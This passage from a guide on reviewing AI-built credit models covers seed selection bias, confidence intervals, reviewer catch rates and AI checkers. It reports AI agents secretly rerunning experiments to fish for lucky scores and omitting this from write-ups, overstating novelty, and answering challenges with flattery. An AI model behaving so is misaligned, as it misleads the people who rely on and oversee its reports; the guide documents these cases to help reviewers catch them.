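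| The best of many runs appears as the typical result | How many runs were there, and what did the others score? | The average of all runs, then fresh test data for the chosen one |
| The baseline is weak | Did the old method get the same data and effort? | Retraining the old method under equal conditions |
| A correlation becomes a cause | What happens when only this one thing changes? | A refit with one change, or a randomised trial |
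| The claim covers untested groups or periods | Which borrowers and which months did the test include? | Fresh test data from the missing ones |

### Whether a lead of 0.007 could be chance

The candidate's AUC is 0.887 and the incumbent's is 0.880, but both depend partly on which loans were in the test set. Because the test set has only 300 defaults, a common approximation gives the candidate's AUC a 95% confidence interval of about 0.862 to 0.912. That interval is about seven times as wide as the difference between the two AUCs.

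That interval alone slightly understates the evidence for the candidate. Both models scored the same loans, and a test set with many easy cases raises both AUCs, so the difference between them varies less than either AUC does. A *paired comparison* measures the difference directly. A program draws 10,000 loans at random from the test set, allowing repeats, computes both AUCs on those loans and records the difference. It does this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. In the invented example, the interval runs from −0.009 to 0.023, so the candidate could be clearly better than the incumbent or slightly worse. The same procedure works for whichever main metric the lender chose in advance.

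This interval accounts for chance in the choice of loans, but not for chance in training or the possibility that somebody picked this run because it scored well.

### The best of 20 runs

The list of runs shows that the assistant trained the candidate 20 times, changing only the random seed, and tested every version on the same 10,000 loans. The 20 AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.004. The scorecard gives the highest, 0.887, and the report doesn't mention the other 19.

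If the scores vary independently and follow a bell curve, the expected best of n runs is

expected best = μ + c_n × σ

where μ is the true average score and σ is the standard deviation. The multiplier c_n is the average maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve, and for 20 draws it is 1.87. Suppose the new method is on average exactly as good as the incumbent, so that μ is 0.880. The best of 20 runs would then score, on average, 0.880 + 1.87 × 0.004 = 0.8875. That is slightly more than the candidate's 0.887, so selection alone can explain the whole gain.

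The expected best rises with the number of attempts even though the method stays the same:

| Runs | Multiplier | Expected best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.8800 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.8847 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.8875 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.8900 |

Under the same assumptions, a single run would reach 0.887 about 4% of the time, but the best of 20 runs would reach it about 56% of the time. A reviewer who doesn't know the number of runs can't tell whether the score is remarkable.

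The reviewer can also calculate the average from the run list instead of assuming it. The 20 AUCs average 0.880, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.878 to 0.882, so the new method does about as well as the incumbent on these loans. However, all 20 runs used "collection_calls_90d", and the average may well be lower without that column.

One could reasonably object that the lender would deploy one saved model, not an average, and that the best seed may really have produced a better model. Some of the variation between seeds could reflect real differences between the models, and some is luck with these particular loans. Fresh test data can separate the two, because the luck won't carry over to loans that played no part in choosing the seed. The assistant could have avoided the problem by choosing the seed on a separate set of loans and using the test set only once.

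The fresh test would have to be large to detect a lead this small. Another 10,000 loans would again give an interval of about 0.016 on either side of the measured difference. Narrowing that to 0.007 would take about 50,000 loans, including about 1,500 that defaulted. A small lender may never have that many, and then it can't tell the two models apart by AUC.

AI assistants sometimes pick lucky runs in real work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which assesses the model's abilities and risks, describes a session in which the model was making a program faster. At the end of the session, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, under names such as "grind" and "finalgrind". It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but logged a single run of 7.473 as "NEW BEST". That run was about two standard deviations from the usual result,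 and at least one such outlier was very likely with so many repeats.

### InnovationEval and the undisclosed reruns

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found the same behaviour in a controlled test, and there it reached the final write-ups. In October they published early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as a recent human one. The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

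Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each was asked to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong baseline, with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The agents had to propose ideas, implement them, analyse the results and keep trying until they succeeded or gave up.

GPT-5.6 Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training significantly slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that followed the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

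When progress stalled, both agents, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a useless method more likely to look good by chance. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that the agents then submitted the best result for each dataset. But Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them.

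Both write-ups also overstated how new the methods were. They described the mechanisms in detail but barely acknowledged existing work, even where the agents' own reasoning showed that the agents had built on it. Owen and Bye consider the problem to be what the write-ups left out, rather than anything directly untrue. Checking each sentence against the files would therefore have missed much of the problem.

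Two newer models probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, but they still didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by working from a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It had searched the starting code for that name but didn't mention SDPO in its account.

Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent. They tested a handful of agents on a single technique, so the 15% is weak evidence about other research tasks. The undisclosed reruns are more relevant to a lender, because an assistant can do the same on any task where it can run a test many times and report one score.

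### Agents that gave up their attractive claims

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) saw nearly the opposite. They gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers and asked an author of each paper to grade the result. One question was about the "personas" that language models take on. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer resembles its training data, a problem lenders also face. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credit for graphics chips.

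Before seeing any results, 7 of 11 surveyed coauthors expected the agents to cherry-pick results or p-hack (try different analyses until one looks significant). Kirgis and colleagues then read the agents' code and the raw record of their work and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents had started with attractive claims, but when the tests failed, they dropped those claims and reported negative results. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misrepresented a result. The supervising agent, which had been told to double-check the helpers, caught all five before the final draft.

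The original authors rejected both papers anyway, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In the project on changed data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. It reported its experiments honestly, but its conclusion went far beyond them. Viet Nguyen, who graded the project, called this "a huge leap" and compared it to proof by example.

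A lender's assistant could make the same mistake by reporting "no loss of performance among self-employed borrowers" from a group with 20 defaults. If the model caught 10 of them, its true recall for that group could be from about 27% to 73%. A test that small can miss a serious decline, so finding no decline is weak evidence that performance held steady.

The other reviewer, David Africa, wrote that the results seemed to come from choices made after the fact, which seems to conflict with the finding that nobody cherry-picked. Both may be true, because Kirgis and colleagues were checking for deception in favour of a marketable result. An agent that tests its idea on a small, hand-picked dataset and honestly reports the failure would pass that check.

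Africa also complained that heavy hedging obscured what the agent had done. The agents' own AI reviewer had rejected every draft over fifteen rounds, and the agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Caveats don't make a weak experiment stronger, though a reader may take so many of them as a sign of care. The reviewer of a loan report should pick out the caveats that could change the promotion decision and ask for a test of each.

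### Why the two studies differ

The choice of model doesn't explain the difference. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had left its reruns out of its InnovationEval write-up. This time it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding.

The task seems a better explanation. In InnovationEval, agents had to beat a baseline score, and a lucky rerun raises the score directly. The agents in the other study had to satisfy reviewers who would read the whole paper and could challenge its reasoning, so a lucky number helped them less. They also received repeated criticism as they worked. But this explanation is tentative, because each study involved only a few runs and the researchers were looking for somewhat different faults.

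If it is right, lenders have more to learn from InnovationEval, because "build a model that beats the incumbent's AUC" is the same kind of instruction. They could instead ask whether a new model would be better and say that "no" is an acceptable answer. They should still require the list of runs, since rewording the instruction is unlikely to remove the temptation entirely.

### Weak baselines, untested causes and missing borrowers

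A comparison can also mislead when one side gets less training. In the personas project, the agent overturned its own headline claim when it tested a rival method with an identical training budget. The lender's assistant trained the candidate 20 times and used the incumbent as it stood. That is fair if the only question is whether to replace the current incumbent, but it is poor evidence that the new *method* is better, because the incumbent's method might do just as well if somebody retrained it on the same loans with 20 attempts. Retraining might also be cheaper than switching, so the reviewer should ask for a comparison with a retrained incumbent too.

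Claims about causes need a different test. In the lender's records, borrowers who received many collection calls defaulted more often. Missed payments lead to the calls and often to default, so this pattern would not justify an assistant's conclusion that the calls push people into default. To learn what the calls do, the lender would have to vary them at random among similar borrowers and compare the outcomes. To test a claim about the model, such as "the new feature produced the improvement," a reviewer can refit the model without that feature. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the newer models in InnovationEval, presented a single change as its main innovation, although the change contributed little to its score.

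An assistant can produce a convincing explanation without testing anything. In one session described in Anthropic's system card, a user asked Mythos Preview whether a piece of code was necessary. The model said no and gave an elaborate reason for the code's existence, then reversed itself and said the program would fail without it. When the user asked for a test, two quick requests showed that the program would not fail. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also cite research suggesting that agents may defend mechanisms their own data contradict. The reviewer should therefore look for the experiment behind each causal explanation in a report, and treat the explanation as a guess if there isn't one.

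Calling a model "clearly superior" implies that it is better at all times and in all places, which is more than any one test can cover. If all 10,000 loans date from years of low unemployment, the test is weak evidence of how either model would do in a recession. A test on the most recent loans with known outcomes, none of them used in training, is closer to the conditions in which the lender will use the model. The lender should also check whether the test included the regions and types of loan for which it plans to use the model.

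The candidate is harder to test on rejected applicants. The lender knows who defaulted only among people it lent to, and it chose those people partly by using the incumbent. The test set therefore can't show how the candidate would perform on applicants the incumbent turned away, even though a new model matters most where the two disagree. The lender could get the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of these applicants, but this would cause some extra defaults. Otherwise the conclusion has to be limited to the kinds of borrower the lender already accepts.

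### Early successes that shrank

People who read an assistant's work can also conclude too much from it. In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic heard several claims that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. The company followed up on each one and found the contribution was real but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood". In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. In others, it was less clear who deserved credit once investigators had the full timeline.

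Anthropic notes that this exercise has a selection bias because it covered only positive claims. The effect is similar to choosing the best of 20 seeds. Claims attract attention because they look impressive, and some look impressive partly because of luck or misunderstanding, so they tend to seem weaker when re-examined. Investigating unimpressive results might have turned up some that people had underrated. This gives a lender reason to expect a celebrated early result to shrink somewhat in later tests, even if nobody did anything wrong.

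An outside team that tested an early version of the model found similar ability and overstatement. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning task, while Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers also said the model drew "overconfident conclusions" and did not test hypotheses enough, though they had given it little time.

The problem persists in newer models. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which helped expert teams with biology tasks. Anthropic rated the model highly capable at computational analysis but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

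### What the assistant's stated confidence is worth

If a reviewer asks the assistant how sure it is, the answer is only one of several possible signals, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out. A language model also assigns internal probabilities to the text it produces, which users normally don't see. These can be well calibrated when the confidence it expresses in words is not, or the reverse.

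An AI assistant's wording tends to be too confident. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models on a range of reasoning tasks, found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The gap was larger on hard tasks, and on the easiest tasks the models were underconfident. The assistant's stated confidence is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where a reviewer most needs help.

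An assistant's stated confidence is still some guide to its accuracy. In *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025), models answered questions about software development and then stated their confidence. Accuracy rose with confidence for every model, but every model overestimated its accuracy. A reviewer could therefore use low stated confidence to decide what to check first, but shouldn't skip a check because stated confidence is high.

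None of these tests involved an assistant stating its confidence in a finished data analysis. Most research on the subject uses factual questions and classification tasks with one right answer, and *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) warns that the results transfer imperfectly to measurements that involve judgement. The nearest evidence is from Kirgis and colleagues, who found in earlier tests that current models were poor at telling which of their tasks had succeeded, even as their accuracy improved. In the two research projects, the agents' AI reviewer mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the human experts rejected outright.

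A lender can collect its own evidence by recording the assistant's stated confidence in each conclusion and later noting whether the conclusion was right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n is the total number of conclusions, and each group m contains n_m conclusions with similar stated confidence. Suppose the assistant was 90% sure of 50 conclusions and got 35 right, and 60% sure of another 50 and got 30 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.10.

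The lender should also check whether the conclusions with higher stated confidence were right more often, because a low ECE doesn't show this. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that always states its overall success rate as its confidence. If it is right 80% of the time and says "80%" every time, its calibration is perfect, but its stated confidence doesn't help anyone find the wrong 20%.

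### Rewriting the loan report's conclusion

The assistant's report doesn't give a confidence level, only the word "clearly". The reviewer sends it back with a replacement for the conclusion:

"On 10,000 past loans to approved borrowers, the new method averaged the same AUC as the incumbent over 20 training runs. The best run scored 0.007 higher, a difference that chance alone would likely produce. All the runs used a column that will not be available for new applicants."

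The reviewer also asks the assistant to retrain both methods without the late column, with the same number of seeds for each, and to choose the seeds without using the test loans. A colleague will then score the two chosen models and the incumbent once, on recent loans the assistant has never had access to.

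## Who should review, what reviewers miss and what AI checkers add

The lender's reviewer has now found an invented feature, a late column, unequal thresholds and 19 unreported training runs. Experiments suggest that many people, including those who expect to find mistakes, would miss at least some of these.

### Business users who knew the AI made mistakes

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, asked ten marketing and sales professionals to look for flaws in eight AI-written analyses of a hypothetical TV company's sales. All ten used marketing data at work, but none had worked as a programmer or data scientist. They saw plain-language descriptions of the methods and results, but not the code. The researchers had edited the descriptions where necessary to match the code.

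The participants had good reason to read carefully. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI often made mistakes, some of which might be hard to notice. They had to restate the AI's method before criticising it, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay.

Even so, the group did not catch any flaw consistently. For many flaws, only one person noticed the problem, and all ten missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. They missed omissions most often. When the AI had to add variables that would help predict sales, nobody pointed out a useful one it had left out. Most also overlooked that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, which takes no technical knowledge to notice. Some criticisms were also wrong. For example, one manager wanted to use more of the data for testing than for training.

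Virk and Liu then showed 18 other professionals new AI responses that were divided into clear steps. Half the responses each person saw also listed two alternatives to each step. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but had tested only $1,000. In the first survey, 5 of 10 people noticed this simple flaw. With clear steps, 8 of 9 did, but only 4 of 9 did when the response also listed alternatives. The alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks, so their overall effect is unclear.

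These samples are very small, and a gap as large as the one between 5 of 10 and 8 of 9 would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The AI was Llama 3.1 70B, now an old model. Current assistants probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones left for reviewers are harder to spot. The study is also about people who see only the prose, so it applies more to a manager with ten minutes to spare than to a data scientist with the code and logs.

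### Experts and automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to discount evidence against it. Expertise reduces it in some experiments but doesn't remove it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Their diagnostic accuracy averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the doctors who received error-free recommendations. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how many of the misled doctors would have been right on their own.

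The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists that separates the effect of wrong advice more clearly. The radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

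Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw AI advice. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of the 560 assessments, or about 7%, but the 560 include assessments in which the advice was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In both experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may help explain why it swayed them less.

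The task also matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In those four, experts did tasks from their own work, whereas many of the nine used crowdworkers with no stake in the result. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, the cardiologists who supervised an AI system usually identified its hallucinations. But the hallucination rate came from cardiologists' reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they all missed.

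A lender's reviewer is an expert doing familiar work, which is encouraging. But most errors in an AI-written report give no visible sign, and people seem to be worst at catching those. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. They missed them because they ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem or misread evidence that did reveal it.

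A reviewer's confidence is weak evidence that the review was good. A manager can ask what the reviewer checked and what that check would have shown if the report were wrong. For example, rerunning the script and getting 97.3% again doesn't rule out leakage, because the script would reproduce that score even if leakage had inflated it.

### What makes people check

In *When humans stop thinking*, a study of service workers who failed to check AI output, Le and Kunz claim that people neglected to check when nobody held them accountable for checking. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* mentioned the study in May 2026 but described the main cause less specifically, as nobody paying attention to the errors.

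Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 people, including 160 service employees. In one, participants played an employee at a marketing agency who had to prepare AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Some were told that they were responsible for verifying every post, would submit the posts to a manager and would have to justify their decisions. People with less responsibility for checking became more complacent and accepted more output with errors. The effect was stronger when the task was complex and the workload heavy. When several people's tasks depended on one another, complacent people were even less willing to check.

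Complacency led people to accept fewer errors when they had to answer for the result than when they had to answer for following a procedure. These results come from short role-plays, so the effects may differ in a real job. They still suggest that a lender should name one person who answers for whether the review was right, because a signed checklist can become a formality.

Checking also has to be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Warnings alone have limited effects. In a Boston University study described by Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT was unreliable at summarising sources and at complex maths. The warning led students to check the summaries more often but had no significant effect on how often they checked the maths.

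Attaching the evidence to each claim makes checking easier. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that reports that 31.30% of users abandoned their purchase. The reader can't tell whether this is a percentage of all the visitors in question or only of those who had put something in their cart. In the researchers' system, hovering over the number shows which visitors the analysis included, the steps it took and the intermediate results.

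Two experiments with 90 people each tested whether seeing the steps behind a claim helps people judge its accuracy. When all the claims were correct, people who could see the steps rated them as more accurate than people who got no explanation did. When some claims were wrong, people who could see the steps rated the wrong ones as less accurate than people who got either the code or no explanation did. Rating a claim as doubtful is easier than working out what is wrong with it, but the finding supports putting a tracing sheet next to the scorecard instead of in a separate folder.

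A reviewer who doubts a claim should be careful about arguing with the assistant. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants challenged mistakes in an AI model's output, and the model responded with more persuasion, including flattery. Asking instead for a file, a query or a new test gives the reviewer something to check.

### Expertise, independence and standing

US bank regulators call a proper review of a model *effective challenge*. SR 26-2, guidance issued by the Federal Reserve and two other agencies in April 2026, defines this as critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes. Reviewers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made.

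SR 26-2 replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, so a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, but regulators can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe or unsound practices or breaks the law.

The guidance excludes the AI assistant but covers the loan model it built, even if no person wrote any of the model's code. This is because the guidance defines a model by what it does, which is to turn data into quantitative estimates using statistical, economic or financial theories.

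This exclusion does not justify a lighter review. Under the guidance, whoever validates a model should judge the quality and extent of the evidence from its development. Here, the assistant produced that evidence, so its tests are a developer's tests, however many it ran, and someone else still has to validate the model. That may take more work than usual, because a human developer can usually explain a choice such as the evaluation script's threshold of 0.5 for one model, while the assistant's explanation may be only a guess.

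The exclusion may not last. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, says the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and overrule the output, and stop the system. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is generally a high-risk use, so the loan model would probably come under Article 14 if the lender operated in the EU.

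These duties have not started yet. An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists directly, including credit assessment, and the later one to AI in regulated products. Article 14 also mainly covers overseeing a system in use, so a lender could comply with it and still have promoted the model based on a report that nobody had checked properly.

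For the loan report, the person who instructed the assistant should not be the only reviewer, since they chose the instructions and may want the project to succeed. SR 26-2 says the quality of validation depends on its rigour, not on organisational structure, so a small lender doesn't need a separate department. A data scientist from another team could review the code. Someone from collections should also look at the list of features, because they would know immediately that calls start only after a missed payment. At least one of them needs the authority to stop the promotion.

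### Measuring a review with planted errors

A lender can test how well its reviewers catch errors by planting some in past reports that it has already checked thoroughly, then mixing these with clean reports. The reviewers should know that such tests happen but not which reports are tests. The person who plants the errors keeps a list of them and makes sure that nobody uses an altered report for a real decision.

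The planted errors should resemble the ones that assistants make, such as a score from the wrong run, a feature that isn't in the data or a conclusion drawn from the best of 20 seeds. Some should be made by deleting text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so basic that the systems caught nearly everything. Subtler errors took several attempts to produce, and many of them were made by removing text.

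A catch should count only if the reviewer says where the error is and what is wrong. The lender also has to count false alarms on the clean reports, or a reviewer who objects to everything will get a perfect score.

Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60%. Using Wilson's method for small samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. Narrowing it to roughly ten points on either side would take about 90 errors, so most lenders will have to combine results from several years or several reviewers.

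Even a rough catch rate helps estimate how many errors will get through review. If 30 of every 100 reports contain one material error, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors misses 12. At the ends of the interval for the catch rate, the reviewer would miss about 7 or 18. If a second reviewer with the same catch rate also checks every report, and the two reviewers' misses are independent, about 5 errors get past both (30 × 0.4 × 0.4).

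Misses often aren't independent, because some errors are hard for everyone. If each reviewer misses a share m of the errors and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 0.4 and 30 faulty reports, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Faulty reports that pass both reviewers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 |
| 0.25 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 12 |

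Two reviewers will tend to miss the same errors if they have the same training, read the same polished summary and receive the same incomplete folder. Neither can notice a discarded run that is missing from all the records they have. Le and Kunz's results on shared tasks suggest that each reviewer may also relax because the other is checking. The lender can reduce the overlap by having one reviewer start from the report and the other from the run list, and by keeping their findings separate until both have finished.

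### How much AI checkers catch

Many organisations have started using AI to check AI. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, November 2026) reports a survey in which 56% of UK business leaders said they had relied on AI output for a major decision and later found that the output was wrong or misleading.

The case for AI checkers is strong. A person can't read 600,000 lines of code before a deadline, but a set of AI checkers might read them overnight. They can compare the four-hundredth number with its source as thoroughly as the first, and they cost very little. But the evidence on how much they catch is mixed, and results depend heavily on the model and the instructions.

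The weakest results come from an August 2026 audit, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026), which planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts and had two language models review them. Each error contradicted something elsewhere in the manuscript, so a careful reader could have found it. The models caught 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers, claims and figures.

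The models also scored papers far too high. Human reviewers had given clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of ten and clearly accepted ones 6.8. The language models' averages ranged only from 7.0 to 8.1, so their scores barely distinguished bad papers from good ones. Half the reviews they wrote without access to the figures described figures anyway. Both Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large are old open-weight models, and current ones do much better.

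In Litvak's test, the best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of 100 planted errors, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.30 per paper. Pooling all the systems' findings raised the total to 93, while running the same model again found nothing more. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that some might be missing. The 19 missing training runs in the loan report are the same kind of omission.

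Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and compared a one-sentence request for a review with detailed instructions. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of errors caught in astrophysics papers and the second is the share in machine-learning papers:

| AI reviewer | One-sentence request | Detailed instructions |
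|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5%, 63.9% | 61.3%, 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7%, 43.9% | 53.3%, 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9%, 11.1% | 37.3%, 51.1% |
| Claude Code, an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 28.8%, 34.4% | 61.0%, 73.3% |

The last row is the most useful one for a lender. In the astrophysics test, Claude Code could run programs under both sets of instructions, but with the short request it only read each paper and replied. With the detailed instructions it wrote 21 multi-line scripts to test the papers' claims. Even then it never retrieved a cited paper, although it had access to them. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, requires retrieval and caught 46.7% of citation errors in astrophysics, against 26.7% for the next best system. It had no such lead in machine learning, where the literature was apparently already in the models' training data. A lender's private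 data won't be in any model's training data, so the lender should list the checks it wants and require the output of each one.

For most systems in this test, under 10% of flags on papers without planted errors were false. But among flags about mathematics, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The number of flags can also be a burden, since a reviewer who receives 50 comments on one report may soon start skimming them. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on ten papers, and nobody established how many of those that didn't match a planted error were correct.

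Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, May 2025) tested models on 91 errors that researchers had admitted in their own published papers. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a known error. Models have improved a lot since then, but part of the difference between 21% and 71% could come from the type of error.

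### Shared blind spots and leniency

An AI checker may well miss the same errors as the assistant that wrote the report. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If two AI checkers' misses were that correlated, about 10 of the 30 faulty reports would pass both. This number is only an illustration, because checking reports is a different task from forecasting.

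These findings seem to conflict with Litvak's, where pooling several systems helped a great deal. The difference probably lies in how people combine the answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote discards a correct answer that only a minority of models give. A lender that uses several checkers should therefore investigate any serious flag, even if only one checker raises it, and accept more false alarms.

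Leniency in AI checkers is harder to fix. In earlier tests, a language model accepted 19 of 53 unsupported numbers, and a second judge passed twice as many papers as the first, so results can depend heavily on the choice of checker. A new ChatGPT session confirmed an average delivery time that answered the wrong question. But a supervising agent caught all five misreports by its helpers, so AI checks can work well when the checker has clear instructions and access to the underlying work.

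AI checkers can also mistake detail for quality. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. In each pair, one design came from a published paper and the other was altered to include a flaw. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose the sounder design in both presentation orders for about 78% to 79% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Some of the remaining errors may be due to the benchmark, since human validators judged only about 86% of the pairs valid.

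The models tended to pick flawed designs that looked more specific, more transparent or more conventional. In one case, a model identified an information leak but chose the design because it disclosed the leak. An AI checker could make the same mistake with a loan report that clearly described "collection_calls_90d" as a count of collection calls. The order in which the designs were presented also affected the models' choices. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when the researchers scored each order separately, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. A lender that asks a model to compare two reports should ask twice, with the order reversed the second time.

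### Dividing the work

A fixed rule is usually better than a language model for any check the rule can do. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), fewer than 1% of AI-written analyses got their conclusion backwards, for example by reporting support for a hypothesis when the effect pointed the other way. An AI auditor with the full record of each analysis did not consistently catch these errors, but a simple program that compared the sign of the effect with the prediction corrected them.

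People still provide a kind of check that AI checkers often don't. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) examined who caught errors in three experiments run by a team of AI agents and a person. The agents often found problems through code and logs, while the person also checked whether the results made physical sense. Between 8% and 18% of all corrections came from the person catching an agent's error. That share is small, but without the person, some of those errors might have remained.

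For the loan report, a sensible division would be:

| Work | Who does it | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Matching numbers to result files, column names to the schema, and row counts before and after joins | A script with fixed rules | Look at whatever the script could not match |
| Reading all the code and logs, and comparing them with the report | An AI checker from a different developer, with a list of required checks | Open the evidence for every flag that could change the decision |
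| Looking for what is missing, such as runs, groups of borrowers or costs | A person with a checklist, then an AI checker with the same list | Ask for the missing material |
| Judging whether the features, the metric and the results make sense for lending | People who know the business | All of it |
| Deciding whether the review is good enough | The person who answers for it | All of it |

The AI checker should have read-only access to the original files, because a summary by the first assistant could pass on that assistant's mistakes. It shouldn't be told that the report is probably fine, and it should see the first assistant's arguments for promotion only after it has finished checking the evidence. The human reviewers should write down their findings before they read the AI checker's, just as the experts who estimated tumour cells recorded their estimates before they saw any advice.

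The lender should then run the planted-error test on the whole review process as well as on each reviewer. If people catch 12 of 20 errors on their own but only 6 of 20 after reading an AI checker's all-clear, the checker is probably making the review worse, even if it did well when tested alone.

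## Making and recording the promotion decision

Once the reviewers have written down their findings, somebody has to decide what happens to the candidate. There are more options than promoting or rejecting it:

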